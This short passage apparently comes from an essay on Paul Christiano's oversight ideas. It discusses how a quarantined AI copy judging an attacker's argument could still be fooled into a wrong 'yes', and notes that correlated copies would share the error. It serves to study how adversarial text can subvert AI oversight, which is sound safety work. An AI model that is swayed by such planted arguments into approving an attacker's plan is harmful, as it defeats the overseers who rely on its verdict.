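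Christiano faces a harder case when the decision depends on judging the attacker's text. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether an argument for a plan is sound. The planner never reads the argument, so it has to ask a quarantined copy for a verdict. A "yes" or "no" can't carry hidden instructions, but a wrong "yes" may be all the attacker wants. Other copies that read the same argument would probably give the same verdict.
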